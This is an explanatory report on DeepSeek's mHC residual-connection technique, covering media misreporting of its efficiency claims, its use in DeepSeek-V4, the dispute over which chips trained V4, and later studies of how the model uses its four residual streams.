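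DeepSeek could have made the claim to Bloomberg separately. This seems unlikely, because the story quotes the authors twice, both times from the paper's abstract.

The phrase "rigorous infrastructure optimisation to ensure efficiency" in one of those quotations may explain the mistake. It refers to DeepSeek's work on kernels, recalculation and scheduling. With these measures, mHC needs fewer computing resources than unoptimised hyper-connections, but a model using mHC still takes 6.7% longer to train than an ordinary model of the same size on the same text.

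The best defence of Bloomberg's wording is that mHC, which reaches a lower loss with nearly the same compute, could also match the ordinary model's loss with less compute. By the estimate from Moonshot's scaling curve, it would need about 14% less chip time, and about 14% less electricity if the chips draw the same power throughout.

V3's main training run took 2.664 million H800-hours. At 700 watts per chip, the chips alone would have used about 1,865 megawatt-hours.

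| Use of mHC | Change in chip time | Change in electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Same model size and text, better model | +6.7% | about +125 MWh |
| Training stops at the old quality | about −14% | about −260 MWh |

The saving in the second row assumes that a gain estimated from much smaller models would hold at V3's size. It also assumes that DeepSeek would stop at V3's quality, which it didn't. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the larger of the two V4 models uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took about three times as much arithmetic as V3's.

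Bloomberg's claim about computation is therefore defensible as a statement about what mHC makes possible at a fixed quality. Its claim about energy is only an inference from that. Bloomberg could have presented the inference as its own, but was wrong to attribute it to the authors.

### "Forced researchers to pursue unconventional methods"

Bloomberg made this claim in its own voice, about Chinese AI companies in general. It did not say that the restrictions had led to mHC, but readers would naturally have drawn that conclusion because the story was about mHC.

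The paper neither supports nor rules out that conclusion. It doesn't name a chip model or mention export rules. Xie and colleagues wrote that they did the work because hyper-connections became unstable in larger models and the wider residual stream required too much memory traffic. Labs with unlimited access to Nvidia chips would face both problems. But researchers seldom discuss trade policy in technical papers, so the omission is weak evidence about what motivated Xie and colleagues.

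The paper's survey of earlier research is more informative. It cites nine papers published since 2020 as part of a shift towards widening the residual stream. Two of the 2025 papers came from researchers at Google, which designs its own AI chips and is not held back by US export rules. Changing the residual connection was unusual in a large commercial model, but US researchers were trying similar ideas even though no restriction forced them to.

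Bloomberg's premise, that the US was keeping the most advanced chips from China, was broadly right, since Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell, remained off limits. DW reported that the obstacle to getting the H200 soon became China's own import block. A legal ban doesn't prove that a lab has no access to the chips, however. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* presented evidence that DeepSeek had used Blackwell chips to create one of the V4 models.

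### V4 in April instead of R2 in February

Bloomberg also reported that papers like this one had foreshadowed major DeepSeek models, and that the company's next flagship, "widely dubbed the R2", was expected around the Spring Festival in February. The mHC paper doesn't mention a forthcoming model, and its only hint of one is a remark that large in-house training runs supported the results.

DeepSeek has a record of publishing a technique before using it in a flagship model. It described its mixture-of-experts design in January 2024 and used it in V2 that May. In August 2024 its researchers published a way of spreading work evenly among the experts, and V3 used it that December. mHC later became part of V4.

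DeepSeek published Engram two weeks after mHC, and the South China Morning Post discussed the two together as signs of what the next major models might contain. But *DeepSeek-V4* lists Engram only among directions for future work. A DeepSeek paper therefore shows what the company is working on, but not that the next model will include it. People can also easily overrate how well the papers predict later models, because they remember the ones whose methods appeared in a famous model.

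By then, R2 had already been expected for a year. It was to succeed R1, the reasoning model of January 2025, and DeepSeek had planned to release it in May 2025, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek's R2 AI Model Could Create Too Much Demand for Nvidia Chips* (2025). By late June the company had no release date because Liang Wenfeng was dissatisfied with the model's performance. Reuters took this from a story in The Information headlined "DeepSeek's Progress Stalled by U.S. Export Controls".

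Another explanation appeared in August 2025. According to anonymous sources cited by SiliconANGLE (2025), DeepSeek had tried to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a successful run, even with a team of Huawei engineers on site. The engineers had more success getting the chips to run a finished model.

The Spring Festival fell on 17 February 2026, and DeepSeek released no flagship then. A preview of V4 followed on Friday 24 April, more than nine weeks later, as Muller (2026), in *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model*, reported. The analysts quoted in January had done better than the general expectation:

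| Forecast in January 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Bloomberg: R2 expected around the Spring Festival | V4 in late April |
| Wei Sun: probably no separate R2; mHC could be the backbone of V4 | V4 used mHC and included reasoning as a setting |
| Lian Jye Su: DeepSeek would "definitely" use mHC in its new model | Correct |
| Lian Jye Su: rival labs might develop their own versions | Moonshot tested a variant of mHC and published an alternative |

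Sun had noticed that DeepSeek was already merging its reasoning work into the V3 series, so a separate reasoning model no longer made much sense. In V4, users choose how much effort the model puts into reasoning. Robert Lea and Jasmine Lyu, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, were also roughly right about the timing, though not the name, when they wrote that R2 could launch "in the next few months".

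### Why a link to the chip rules seemed plausible

Reporters had good reasons to connect DeepSeek's efficiency paper with export controls. A year earlier, R1 had shown that a Chinese company could build a model close to the best American ones despite the restrictions, and Nvidia's share price had plunged. When V4 came out, The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* (2026) still measured the company against that event. Investors would naturally ask whether any new DeepSeek method would again reduce the demand for chips.

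There was also a real precedent, since DeepSeek's engineers had explained in detail how they designed V3 around the H800's slow links, and Liang had named chip restrictions, rather than money, as the company's main problem. UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* quoted that remark and connected it with more efficient training. Wendy Chang, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, listed the methods there, including custom communication between chips and smaller number formats. She added that many of them weren't new, and that the achievement was combining them.

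But several of V3's methods reduced traffic between chips, whereas mHC increases it. A reporter who knew only that both were described as efficient would have had no reason to notice the difference.

The reports about R2 also point the other way. If a shortage of chips delayed R2, the controls held DeepSeek back at least as much as they made it inventive. Both effects can be real, but headlines usually mention only one. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (November 2026) is a pessimistic example.

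### How later reports went beyond Bloomberg

Bloomberg attributed the energy claim to the authors and spoke only in general terms about what researchers had been forced to do. Within days, other outlets had dropped these qualifications.

The investment site Invezz put the chip rules in its headline, *DeepSeek reveals efficient AI training method as China tries beat chip curbs*. Much of the article follows Bloomberg's closely, including the order of the facts at the end. But Invezz stated as fact that the technique was designed to lower energy consumption, without mentioning the authors. It also wrote that the paper highlights how Chinese companies work around their limited access to chips. In Bloomberg's story, that had been the reporter's interpretation.

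On 5 January, *DeepSeek outlines new AI training method*, from the Singapore-based outlet KrASIA, made the same change in a single sentence: "the paper highlights China's drive for innovation amid US chip export restrictions". This suggests that the paper discusses export restrictions, which it doesn't. KrASIA also shortened Bloomberg's "computational and energy demands" to "energy efficiency", which dropped the claim about computation, where Bloomberg had some basis, and kept the one about energy, where it had none.

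The payments news site PYMNTS, in *DeepSeek Takes a Shot at AI Cost Structure*, cited Bloomberg for the claim that DeepSeek itself had presented mHC as a way to get more out of "limited compute resources". Bloomberg's story contains no such statement from DeepSeek. PYMNTS described the method more carefully, saying that it improves performance without a proportional rise in training costs, which allows for some rise, as the paper does.

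Bloomberg had reported a general expectation that R2 would launch around the Lunar New Year, but TMTPost's *DeepSeek Unveils New AI Development Method in Research Paper* (2026) reported on 4 January that DeepSeek itself had said it probably would. The mHC paper contains no such announcement, and later that month DeepSeek declined to comment to the South China Morning Post on reports of a V4 release around the same holiday. On 6 January, Gülen's *DeepSeek introduces Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for R2* (2026) presented mHC as a component of R2 and suggested that DeepSeek could train the model on limited hardware.

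Some outlets stayed closer to what was known. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *DeepSeek Signals Next AI Model Direction With New Training Research* wrote only that the paper offered clues to how DeepSeek planned to scale its models "under tight compute constraints". This describes the company's situation without claiming that the paper discusses those constraints or that US rules alone caused them.

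Others exaggerated the savings without mentioning chip policy. An article excerpted in Briefly's *How DeepSeek's new way to train advanced AI models could disrupt everything* suggested mHC might let engineers build large models "without the huge computational costs that are typically required". Even on the favourable estimate of 14% less chip time, a run that would cost $100 million with ordinary residual connections would still cost about $86 million.

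## April 2026 onwards: mHC in DeepSeek-V4 and the dispute over its chips

On 24 April 2026 DeepSeek released previews of V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash, its first flagship models with mHC. The company's report on them, *DeepSeek-V4*, describes the design in detail. Unlike the V3 report, it doesn't say which chips trained the models or how many chip-hours the training took.

### The same mHC at a much larger scale

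| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 43 | 61 |
| Residual streams | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Numbers per stream | 7,168 | 4,096 | 7,168 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 of 256 | 6 of 256 | 6 of 384 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
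| Training compute, by the rule of thumb | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek kept the mHC paper's settings of four streams and 20 Sinkhorn–Knopp rounds. V4-Pro used about 1,500 times as much compute as the largest model in that paper and has 122 sublayers instead of 60. If the signal grew as much per sublayer as in DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter test, the gain at V4-Pro's depth would rise from 3,000 to roughly 12 million with unconstrained hyper-connections, and from 1.6 to about 2.6 with mHC. DeepSeek didn't publish the actual figure for V4, but both V4 models finished training, so mHC can work at full size. That doesn't show whether mHC still lowers the loss by as much.

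In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Pro came close to the best American models of that spring. At its highest reasoning setting, it scored 93.5% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, against 91.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On SWE-Verified, which tests repairs to real software, it scored 80.6%, against 80.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was much weaker than Gemini at recalling facts, scoring 57.9% on SimpleQA-Verified against Gemini's 75.6%. DeepSeek estimated that its reasoning was three to six months behind the best closed models.

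### Savings that come from attention

DeepSeek's best-known efficiency figures for V4 are for very long texts. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per new token and 10% of the stored data that the previous model, V3.2, needed. V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%, respectively. *DeepSeek-V4* credits these savings to two new forms of attention and to smaller number formats.

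In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so both the work and the stored data grow with the length of the text. V4 mostly alternates between two kinds of layer that shorten the list:

- Compressed sparse attention merges the stored numbers for every four tokens into one entry. A cheap scoring step then picks the most relevant entries (1,024 in V4-Pro), and attention reads only those.
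- Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries.

Both kinds of layer also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. For a text of a million tokens, the first kind stores 250,000 entries and the second about 7,800, an average of about 13% of the number of tokens. DeepSeek also stores most of each entry in 8 bits instead of 16. If V3.2 stored as much per token as V3, about 70 kilobytes, it would need 70 gigabytes for a million tokens, nearly all the memory of an H100, while V4-Pro would need about 7 gigabytes.

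V4-Pro's reduction in computation depends on the length of the text. It uses 49 billion parameters per token, compared with 37 billion for V3.2, so it does about a third more arithmetic than V3.2 on a short question.

mHC contributes to neither saving. By the count of 240 operations per number in a stream, it adds about 0.2% to V4-Pro's arithmetic. DeepSeek credits it instead with a more capable model and with stable signals across many layers.

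DeepSeek had to solve a small problem to run mHC reliably. Calculating the 24 weights for a token takes a narrow matrix multiplication, which DeepSeek has to split among several of a chip's processing units when batches are very small. If the chip adds up the parts in whatever order they finish, rounding makes the result differ slightly from run to run. DeepSeek therefore stores the parts separately and adds them in a fixed order. This makes the results exactly repeatable, so it is easier to find the cause when training goes wrong.

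### No test of mHC on its own

DeepSeek didn't publish a comparison of V4 with and without mHC. The only measurement of mHC alone in *DeepSeek-V4* is its 6.7% overhead. Between V3.2 and V4, the company also changed the attention, the training data, the arrangement of the experts and the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter adjustments.

The benchmark results for the base models, before any training to follow instructions, can't isolate mHC either. The table compares them with mHC's gains in the 27-billion-parameter experiment, in percentage points:

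| Benchmark | mHC's gain at 27 billion parameters | V4-Flash compared with V3.2 | V4-Pro compared with V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | +7.2 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| GSM8K | +7.1 | −0.3 | +1.5 |
| DROP | +6.9 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| MMLU | +4.4 | +0.9 | +2.3 |
| MATH | +4.0 | −3.1 | +4.0 |
| TriviaQA | +3.3 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| HellaSwag | +1.0 | −0.7 | +1.6 |

mHC helped most on BBH, GSM8K and DROP in the small experiment, and V4-Pro barely improved on V3.2 in those three. This doesn't mean that mHC stopped working. V3.2 already scored between 87% and 92% on them, so there was little left to gain. V4-Pro's largest improvements were in factual knowledge, where its score on SimpleQA-Verified rose from 28.3% to 55.2%. DeepSeek expects a model with more parameters to retain more facts, and V4-Pro has more than twice as many as V3.2.

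V4-Flash beat V3.2 on 17 of 24 benchmarks while using about a third as many parameters per token. DeepSeek credits this to a combination of better architecture, data and training methods. V4-Flash also trained on more than twice as many tokens as V3, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from mHC.

DeepSeek acknowledged that V4's design had become "relatively complex" because, to reduce risk, it had kept many components that had passed preliminary tests. It planned to find out which were essential. The preliminary tests may well have included mHC, but the results aren't public.

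On 10 September 2026 DeepSeek (2026) introduced V4.1-Flash, a 552-billion-parameter model with a new architecture that uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. The company retired V4-Flash and, from 14 September, redirected V4-Pro requests to the new model. It attributed V4.1-Flash's benchmark results to new pretraining methods and more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score.

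### Loss spikes that mHC did not prevent

V4's training was unstable despite mHC. The loss spiked repeatedly, and when DeepSeek's engineers restarted from an earlier saved state, the spikes eventually returned. They found that the spikes always coincided with extreme values in the expert layers, and that routing tokens to experts seemed to make those values worse.

The first remedy, "anticipatory routing", chooses a token's experts using parameters from some steps earlier and uses the current parameters for everything else. Normally the latest parameters determine both the routing and the experts' calculations, so an extreme value can disturb the routing, which can then produce more extreme values. To avoid loading two sets of parameters at once, the training program fetches each batch of text early, works out the routing and stores the result until it is needed.

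This adds about 20% to training time while it is on, so DeepSeek's software turns it on only after a spike, rewinds training a short way, and later returns to normal training. If it were on for 5% of a run, it would add about 1% to the total time.

The second remedy limits the numbers inside the experts. Each expert multiplies a "gate" value by a second value. Throughout the training of both models, DeepSeek kept the second value between −10 and 10 and capped the gate at 10, so the product stayed roughly between −100 and 100. The engineers wrote that they don't fully understand why either remedy works.

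These spikes are consistent with the mathematics of mHC, because an expert can still produce a huge value and add it to all four streams. But DeepSeek had reported that V3, which used ordinary residual connections, needed no rollbacks. V4-Pro was larger and used a different optimiser, so mHC didn't necessarily cause the spikes, but V4 doesn't show that mHC makes training more stable than ordinary residual connections do.

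### How fast the links between chips need to be

Two changes in V4 concern communication between chips, which the first US rule had restricted. First, DeepSeek dropped V3's limit of four machines per token. A token in V4-Pro goes to six experts, which may now be on six different machines, so its maximum traffic between machines is 50% higher than in V3. In return, the router can always choose the experts with the highest scores. DeepSeek wrote that it had redesigned how it divides work among its chips to keep training efficient, but it didn't describe the new layout.

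The other is a finer way of hiding the traffic. DeepSeek divides the experts into small groups, or waves. While the chips calculate one wave, they fetch the tokens for the next and send back the results of the previous one. *DeepSeek-V4* includes a formula for the link speed needed to hide all the communication this way.

An expert consists of three matrices with *h* × *d* entries each, where *h* is the length of a token's list of numbers and *d* is the expert's inner width. Each entry requires a multiplication and an addition, so processing one token takes 6*hd* operations. The chips send the token in an 8-bit format, which takes *h* bytes, and return the result in a 16-bit format, which takes 2*h*. The ratio is

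6*hd* / 3*h* = 2*d*

V4-Pro's experts have an inner width of 3,072, so there are 6,144 operations for every byte sent. The length *h* cancels out, so this ratio depends only on the width of the experts. A link that carries 1 gigabyte per second is fast enough for a chip that does 6.1 trillion operations per second. For V3 and V4-Flash, whose experts have an inner width of 2,048, the same link supports only 4.1 trillion. By making the experts wider, DeepSeek cut by a third the bandwidth V4-Pro needs for a given amount of arithmetic.

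Here is the rule applied to three Nvidia chips, using their peak speeds for 8-bit numbers:

| Chip | 8-bit peak (trillion operations per second) | Bandwidth needed (GB/s) | Link inside a machine, each direction (GB/s) | Network between machines (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 1,978 | 322 | 200 | 50 |
| H100 | 1,978 | 322 | 450 | 50 |
| H20 | 296 | 48 | 450 | 50 |

At full speed, the H100's link would be fast enough but the H800's slowed link would not. The H20 does so little arithmetic that even the network between machines is just about fast enough.

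In real training, chips run well below these peaks. At the 385 trillion operations per second that DeepSeek measured for V3, V4-Pro would need 63 gigabytes per second, more than the roughly 40 that V3's network delivered. Yet DeepSeek found that communication takes less time than calculation in V4's expert layers, whereas in V3 the two took about the same time.

One possible explanation is that DeepSeek had newer hardware with faster links across many machines, but it may also have sent fewer copies of each token or made the measurement while the model was answering users instead of training. The formula is therefore only a weak clue to which chips DeepSeek used. It does show that a cut in interconnect speed like the one in 2022 would hurt V4-Pro less than V3. DeepSeek advised chipmakers not to keep adding bandwidth beyond this ratio, because the extra chip area would bring little benefit.

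### Which chips trained V4?

A US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained the model on Nvidia's most advanced chips, which US rules barred from sale to China. Other outlets wrote that the company had used Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek's report makes Ascend unlikely for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, but it settles neither claim.

In its report, DeepSeek says it "validated" the wave method on both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. It reported speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for ordinary inference, meaning running a finished model, and up to 1.96 times for jobs that need quick responses, such as generating practice answers for reinforcement learning. It gave no result for pre-training, so the validation does not show that DeepSeek trained V4 on both kinds of chip. DeepSeek released only the version for Nvidia chips.

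Several other details in *DeepSeek-V4* suggest that the model was trained on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek replaced Nvidia's standard library for matrix multiplication with its own code, and it wrote its software so that pre-training, later training and inference would give bit-for-bit identical results. Such an exact match would be very difficult if pre-training had run on another company's chips. DeepSeek also reused its existing software for 8-bit training, while the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip at the time, has no hardware for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. One of the programs depends on a feature that Nvidia introduced with the H100 generation, but the H800, the H20 and the newer Blackwell chips all have it, so we can't tell from this which of them DeepSeek used.

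The amount of compute doesn't establish which chips DeepSeek used either. At V3's measured speed, V4-Pro would take about 7 million H800-hours, which would cost $14 million at the $2 hourly rent DeepSeek previously assumed. V3's cluster of 2,048 H800s could have trained V4-Pro in about 142 days and V4-Flash in another 37, and DeepSeek had 16 months between releasing V3 and V4. It could therefore have trained V4 entirely on chips it had bought legally before October 2023, although that cluster would have had little capacity left for experiments.

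Later reports about V5, DeepSeek's next model, also suggest that V4 was not pre-trained on Ascend chips. Cailian Press (2026), a Chinese financial news service, cited several people in the supply chain when it reported on 3 November that DeepSeek planned to pre-train V5 on Ascend chips and had until then used them mainly for inference. The plan would hardly have been news if DeepSeek had already pre-trained V4 on them.

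The remaining dispute is mostly about which Nvidia chips DeepSeek used and how it got them. The official's claim is consistent with the November 2026 analysis by Unemployment Labs, which found signs of Blackwell in one of the V4 models. Even if both are right, the chips needn't have been in China. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that for most of 2026 a Chinese company could rent Nvidia chips it was not allowed to buy, as long as they were in another country.

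### What Huawei contributed

Huawei had access to V4 before its release. Chipmakers usually want early access so that they can prepare their software to run a new model, and it doesn't imply that Huawei helped to train V4. DeepSeek also needed chips for inference, and said at V4's launch that a shortage of high-end computing power limited the capacity it could offer for the Pro model.

In June, a team led by Huawei post-trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter model on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to the Shenzhen government. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, describes this as full-parameter training, meaning the team adjusted all the weights rather than a small added set. At 16 bytes per parameter, the data structures needed to train the model take up about 26 terabytes, or 26 gigabytes per chip. Keeping so many chips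 working together on one model is an achievement, given that DeepSeek reportedly failed to complete a training run for R2 on Ascend chips in 2025.

Post-training is a much smaller job than pre-training, though. If each chip sustained 300 trillion operations per second, the cluster could post-train V4-Pro on 10 billion tokens in under three hours, but would need just over a year to pre-train it on 33 trillion. A fault that appears once a week might never interrupt post-training, but it would interrupt pre-training about fifty times. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) drew the same distinction and noted that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were struggling with the more complex work of training.

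DeepSeek has since put a lot of work into closing this gap. On 30 September it released Ascend versions of several of its software tools, including those for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between experts. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, see the relationship as an exchange in which DeepSeek gets a supplier and Huawei, which has no leading AI lab of its own, gets one to prove that its chips can train and run frontier models. They consider Huawei's software already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027.

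Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that DeepSeek plans to pre-train V5 on the newer Ascend 950 in 2027, which would test that forecast. The supply of good chips may be a problem. Shan and Patel found many versions of the 950PR, a chip in this family, with different numbers of processor cores and amounts of memory. They explain that only a fraction of the processors and memory stacks meet Huawei's target, so the company combines the weaker ones and sells them as lower-grade models.

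### Sales, rentals and smuggling

Nvidia had still sold no H200s to China by late February 2026. Over the rest of the year, attention in Washington shifted to chips that reached Chinese companies by other routes.

On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia, because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the aim was to stop Chinese developers from renting chips in data centres there and using them over the internet. The rule came too late to affect V4, but if DeepSeek did rent chips abroad, the rule will matter for its later models.

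Smuggling may have supplied far more chips than the licensed trade. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. The estimate doesn't include a number of chips, but if each one needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power between 750,000 and a million. The gigawatt figure is the analysts' own estimate rather than a count, as was SemiAnalysis' earlier figure for DeepSeek's stock.

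Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly acknowledged for the first time that smuggling was taking place when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the chairman, Tim Scott (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules and was strengthening its safeguards.

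Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and about Huang's undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to know why the government had let Huang put national security at risk for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

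Huang's admission makes it more plausible that a Chinese lab could get Blackwell chips, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek did. The White House still described the arrival of the most advanced chips in China as a possibility. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the economic adviser Kevin Hassett said four days before the hearing that the government would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of these chips had reached China.

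### DeepSeek's new money

DeepSeek relied on its founder's hedge fund for funding until June 2026, when it closed its first round of outside investment. It raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion, which made it China's most valuable AI start-up, according to *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that the company raised nearly $16 billion more in October, from investors that included large Chinese technology companies and powerful state-backed institutions.

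The October funding round was mainly for computing power. DeepSeek was also building a large data centre in Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). An industry analyst quoted in the article believed the company was already training a model with more than 2 trillion parameters, and expected most leading Chinese models to reach 5 to 8 trillion in 2027.

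An H200 cost Chinese buyers about $27,000 in January, so $16 billion would pay for about 590,000 of them. That is more than ten times the 50,000 Nvidia chips that SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared in early 2025. But in the month of the second round, Shan and Patel wrote that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". Liang Wenfeng had made much the same complaint in 2024.

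## March to December 2026: what later tests found about mHC

DeepSeek released V4's parameters, so outside researchers could examine how a full-sized mHC model works. In September 2026 a team at Huawei reported that most sublayers of V4-Flash rely on about two of the four streams, and that the streams barely mix in the second half of the model. Other Chinese labs trained their own models with and without mHC. They got about the same reduction in loss as DeepSeek, but found that the reduction hardly depended on the mixing that mHC was designed to stabilise.

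### How V4-Flash uses its four streams

In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 512 passages of web text through V4-Flash and recorded the read, write and mixing weights for every token. The model's 43 layers are numbered 0 to 42.

To measure how many streams a sublayer uses, they scaled its four read weights so that they add up to 1, and calculated

effective streams = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄²)

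They did the same for the write weights. The result ranges from 1, when only one weight is non-zero, to 4, when all four are equal. The average was 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing. All four streams can still be in use when the result is about 2. Weights of 0.65, 0.25, 0.07 and 0.03 give about that value, and the two weakest streams carry a tenth of the total.

Streams 0 and 1 dominate the reading in 32 of the 44 sublayers in layers 0 to 21, and streams 2 and 3 dominate it in 36 of the 42 sublayers after that. So the model as a whole uses all four streams.

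The streams mixed less in deeper layers. In layers 0 to 21, about 9% of each new stream came from the other three on average, and most of that mixing happened at a few sublayers. In layers 22 to 42, the share was under 2%.

The Huawei team then altered the finished model without retraining it. They measured the loss on other web text and the average score on six benchmarks, which was 84.2% before any change. (They reported perplexity, which is e to the power of the loss; the table converts it back.)

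| Change | Rise in loss | Change in average score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the weakest read weight | 0.023 | −0.38 |
| Drop the weakest write weight | 0.027 | −0.05 |
| Keep only two read weights | 0.114 | −2.92 |
| Keep only two write weights | 0.131 | −6.59 |
| No mixing in layers 22–42 | 0.019 | +0.04 |
| No mixing in layers 0–21 | 0.347 | – |
| No mixing anywhere | 0.353 | −3.28 |
| Same mixing for every token in layers 0–21 | 0.002 | −0.25 |

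Reading and writing were cut in separate tests, so the effect on scores of dropping the weakest path from both at once is unknown. Nearly all of the 6.59-point drop in the average score came from the maths problems in GSM8K, where the score fell from 95.8% to 58.2%. The other five scores fell by 0.4 points on average. A model has to write out several steps to solve a GSM8K problem, and one mistake can spoil the answer.

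Zhao and colleagues consider the late mixing nearly dispensable because removing it left the average benchmark score unchanged. But removing it also raised the loss by 0.019, almost as much as the 0.021 advantage that DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter mHC model had over the ordinary one. The comparison is rough because the two numbers come from different models and texts. Still, a change in loss can be about as large as mHC's intended benefit and barely affect benchmark scores.

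In a much smaller model, the streams divided the work differently. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained an mHC model with 781 million parameters, which they published in March. They set two streams to zero, restored one of them, and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions this repaired. Streams 0 and 2 could largely replace each other, with stream 0 repairing 81% of the damage and stream 2 repairing 75%. When streams 1 and 3 were removed, restoring stream 3 repaired 82% and restoring stream 1 only 67%. The model was weak, passing the knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so these results are limited evidence of how a frontier model uses its streams.

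### What tests on a finished model leave open

Removing a part from a trained model shows how much that model has come to depend on it, but a model trained without it might have learned to do the same work in another way. The large rise in loss after early mixing was removed therefore doesn't prove that mHC needs early mixing.

Late mixing might have helped gradients spread between streams early in training, even if the finished model hardly uses it, so its weakness there doesn't show that it was useless. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the final parameters why the late mixing is so weak. It may have been of little use to the model, or the Sinkhorn–Knopp step may have passed on too little of the gradient for the weights to change. DeepSeek also never released a V4-Flash with ordinary residual connections for comparison.

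Alibaba's Qwen team had a related problem with its own four-stream design. According to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), limiting each sublayer to the two streams with the highest weights had almost no effect on loss or benchmarks during pre-training. But the restricted model was clearly worse after post-training, so the team dropped the idea.

### Models trained without mixing

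To find out what mHC contributes to training, researchers have to train the alternatives from scratch. Zhang and colleagues, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the social media company Xiaohongshu, did this at two sizes, and the Qwen team at one. All three are mixture-of-experts models:

| Model (parameters used per token) | Measure | Ordinary | mHC | Four streams, no mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
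| Zhang and colleagues, 15 billion (1 billion) | Loss | 1.678 | 1.659 | 1.660 |
| | Average score | 52.4 | 55.0 | 55.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 30 billion (2 billion) | Loss | 1.579 | 1.561 | 1.561 |
| | Average score | 59.3 | 62.9 | 62.8 |
| Qwen team, 25 billion (3 billion) | Loss | 1.617 | 1.594 | 1.590 |
| | Average score | 50.9 | 54.5 | 54.7 |

mHC lowered the loss by 0.018 to 0.023, so these tests confirm DeepSeek's result. They also show that a model with four streams and no mixing does just as well. The no-mixing figures for Zhang and colleagues come from mHC with the mixing removed. The Qwen team's come from its own design, Gated Residual, which also reads the streams in finer detail, with a separate weight for every number in a stream.

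This seems to contradict DeepSeek's preliminary experiment, in which the mixing weights supplied most of the improvement, but that experiment used hyper-connections, whose mixing is unconstrained. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison at 15 billion parameters with reading and writing fixed, so that every sublayer read the average of the four streams and added its output equally to all of them. The loss was 1.660 with unconstrained mixing, about as good as mHC, and 1.678 with doubly stochastic mixing, no better than the ordinary model.

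That last result follows mathematically, because doubly stochastic mixing leaves the average of the streams unchanged. A model that reads only this average and writes equally to every stream is therefore equivalent to an ordinary residual network with extra operations. Its scores on five benchmarks still differed from the ordinary model's by up to 1.1 points, which gives a rough idea of how much chance affects any single score.

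DeepSeek's constraint therefore removed most of what mixing can contribute, and the improvement came from the learned read and write weights. Either these weights or unconstrained mixing alone is enough to reach mHC's loss. A version that combined the two did slightly better, with a loss of 1.657 and an average score of 56.2, but it brings back the risk of instability that DeepSeek was trying to remove.

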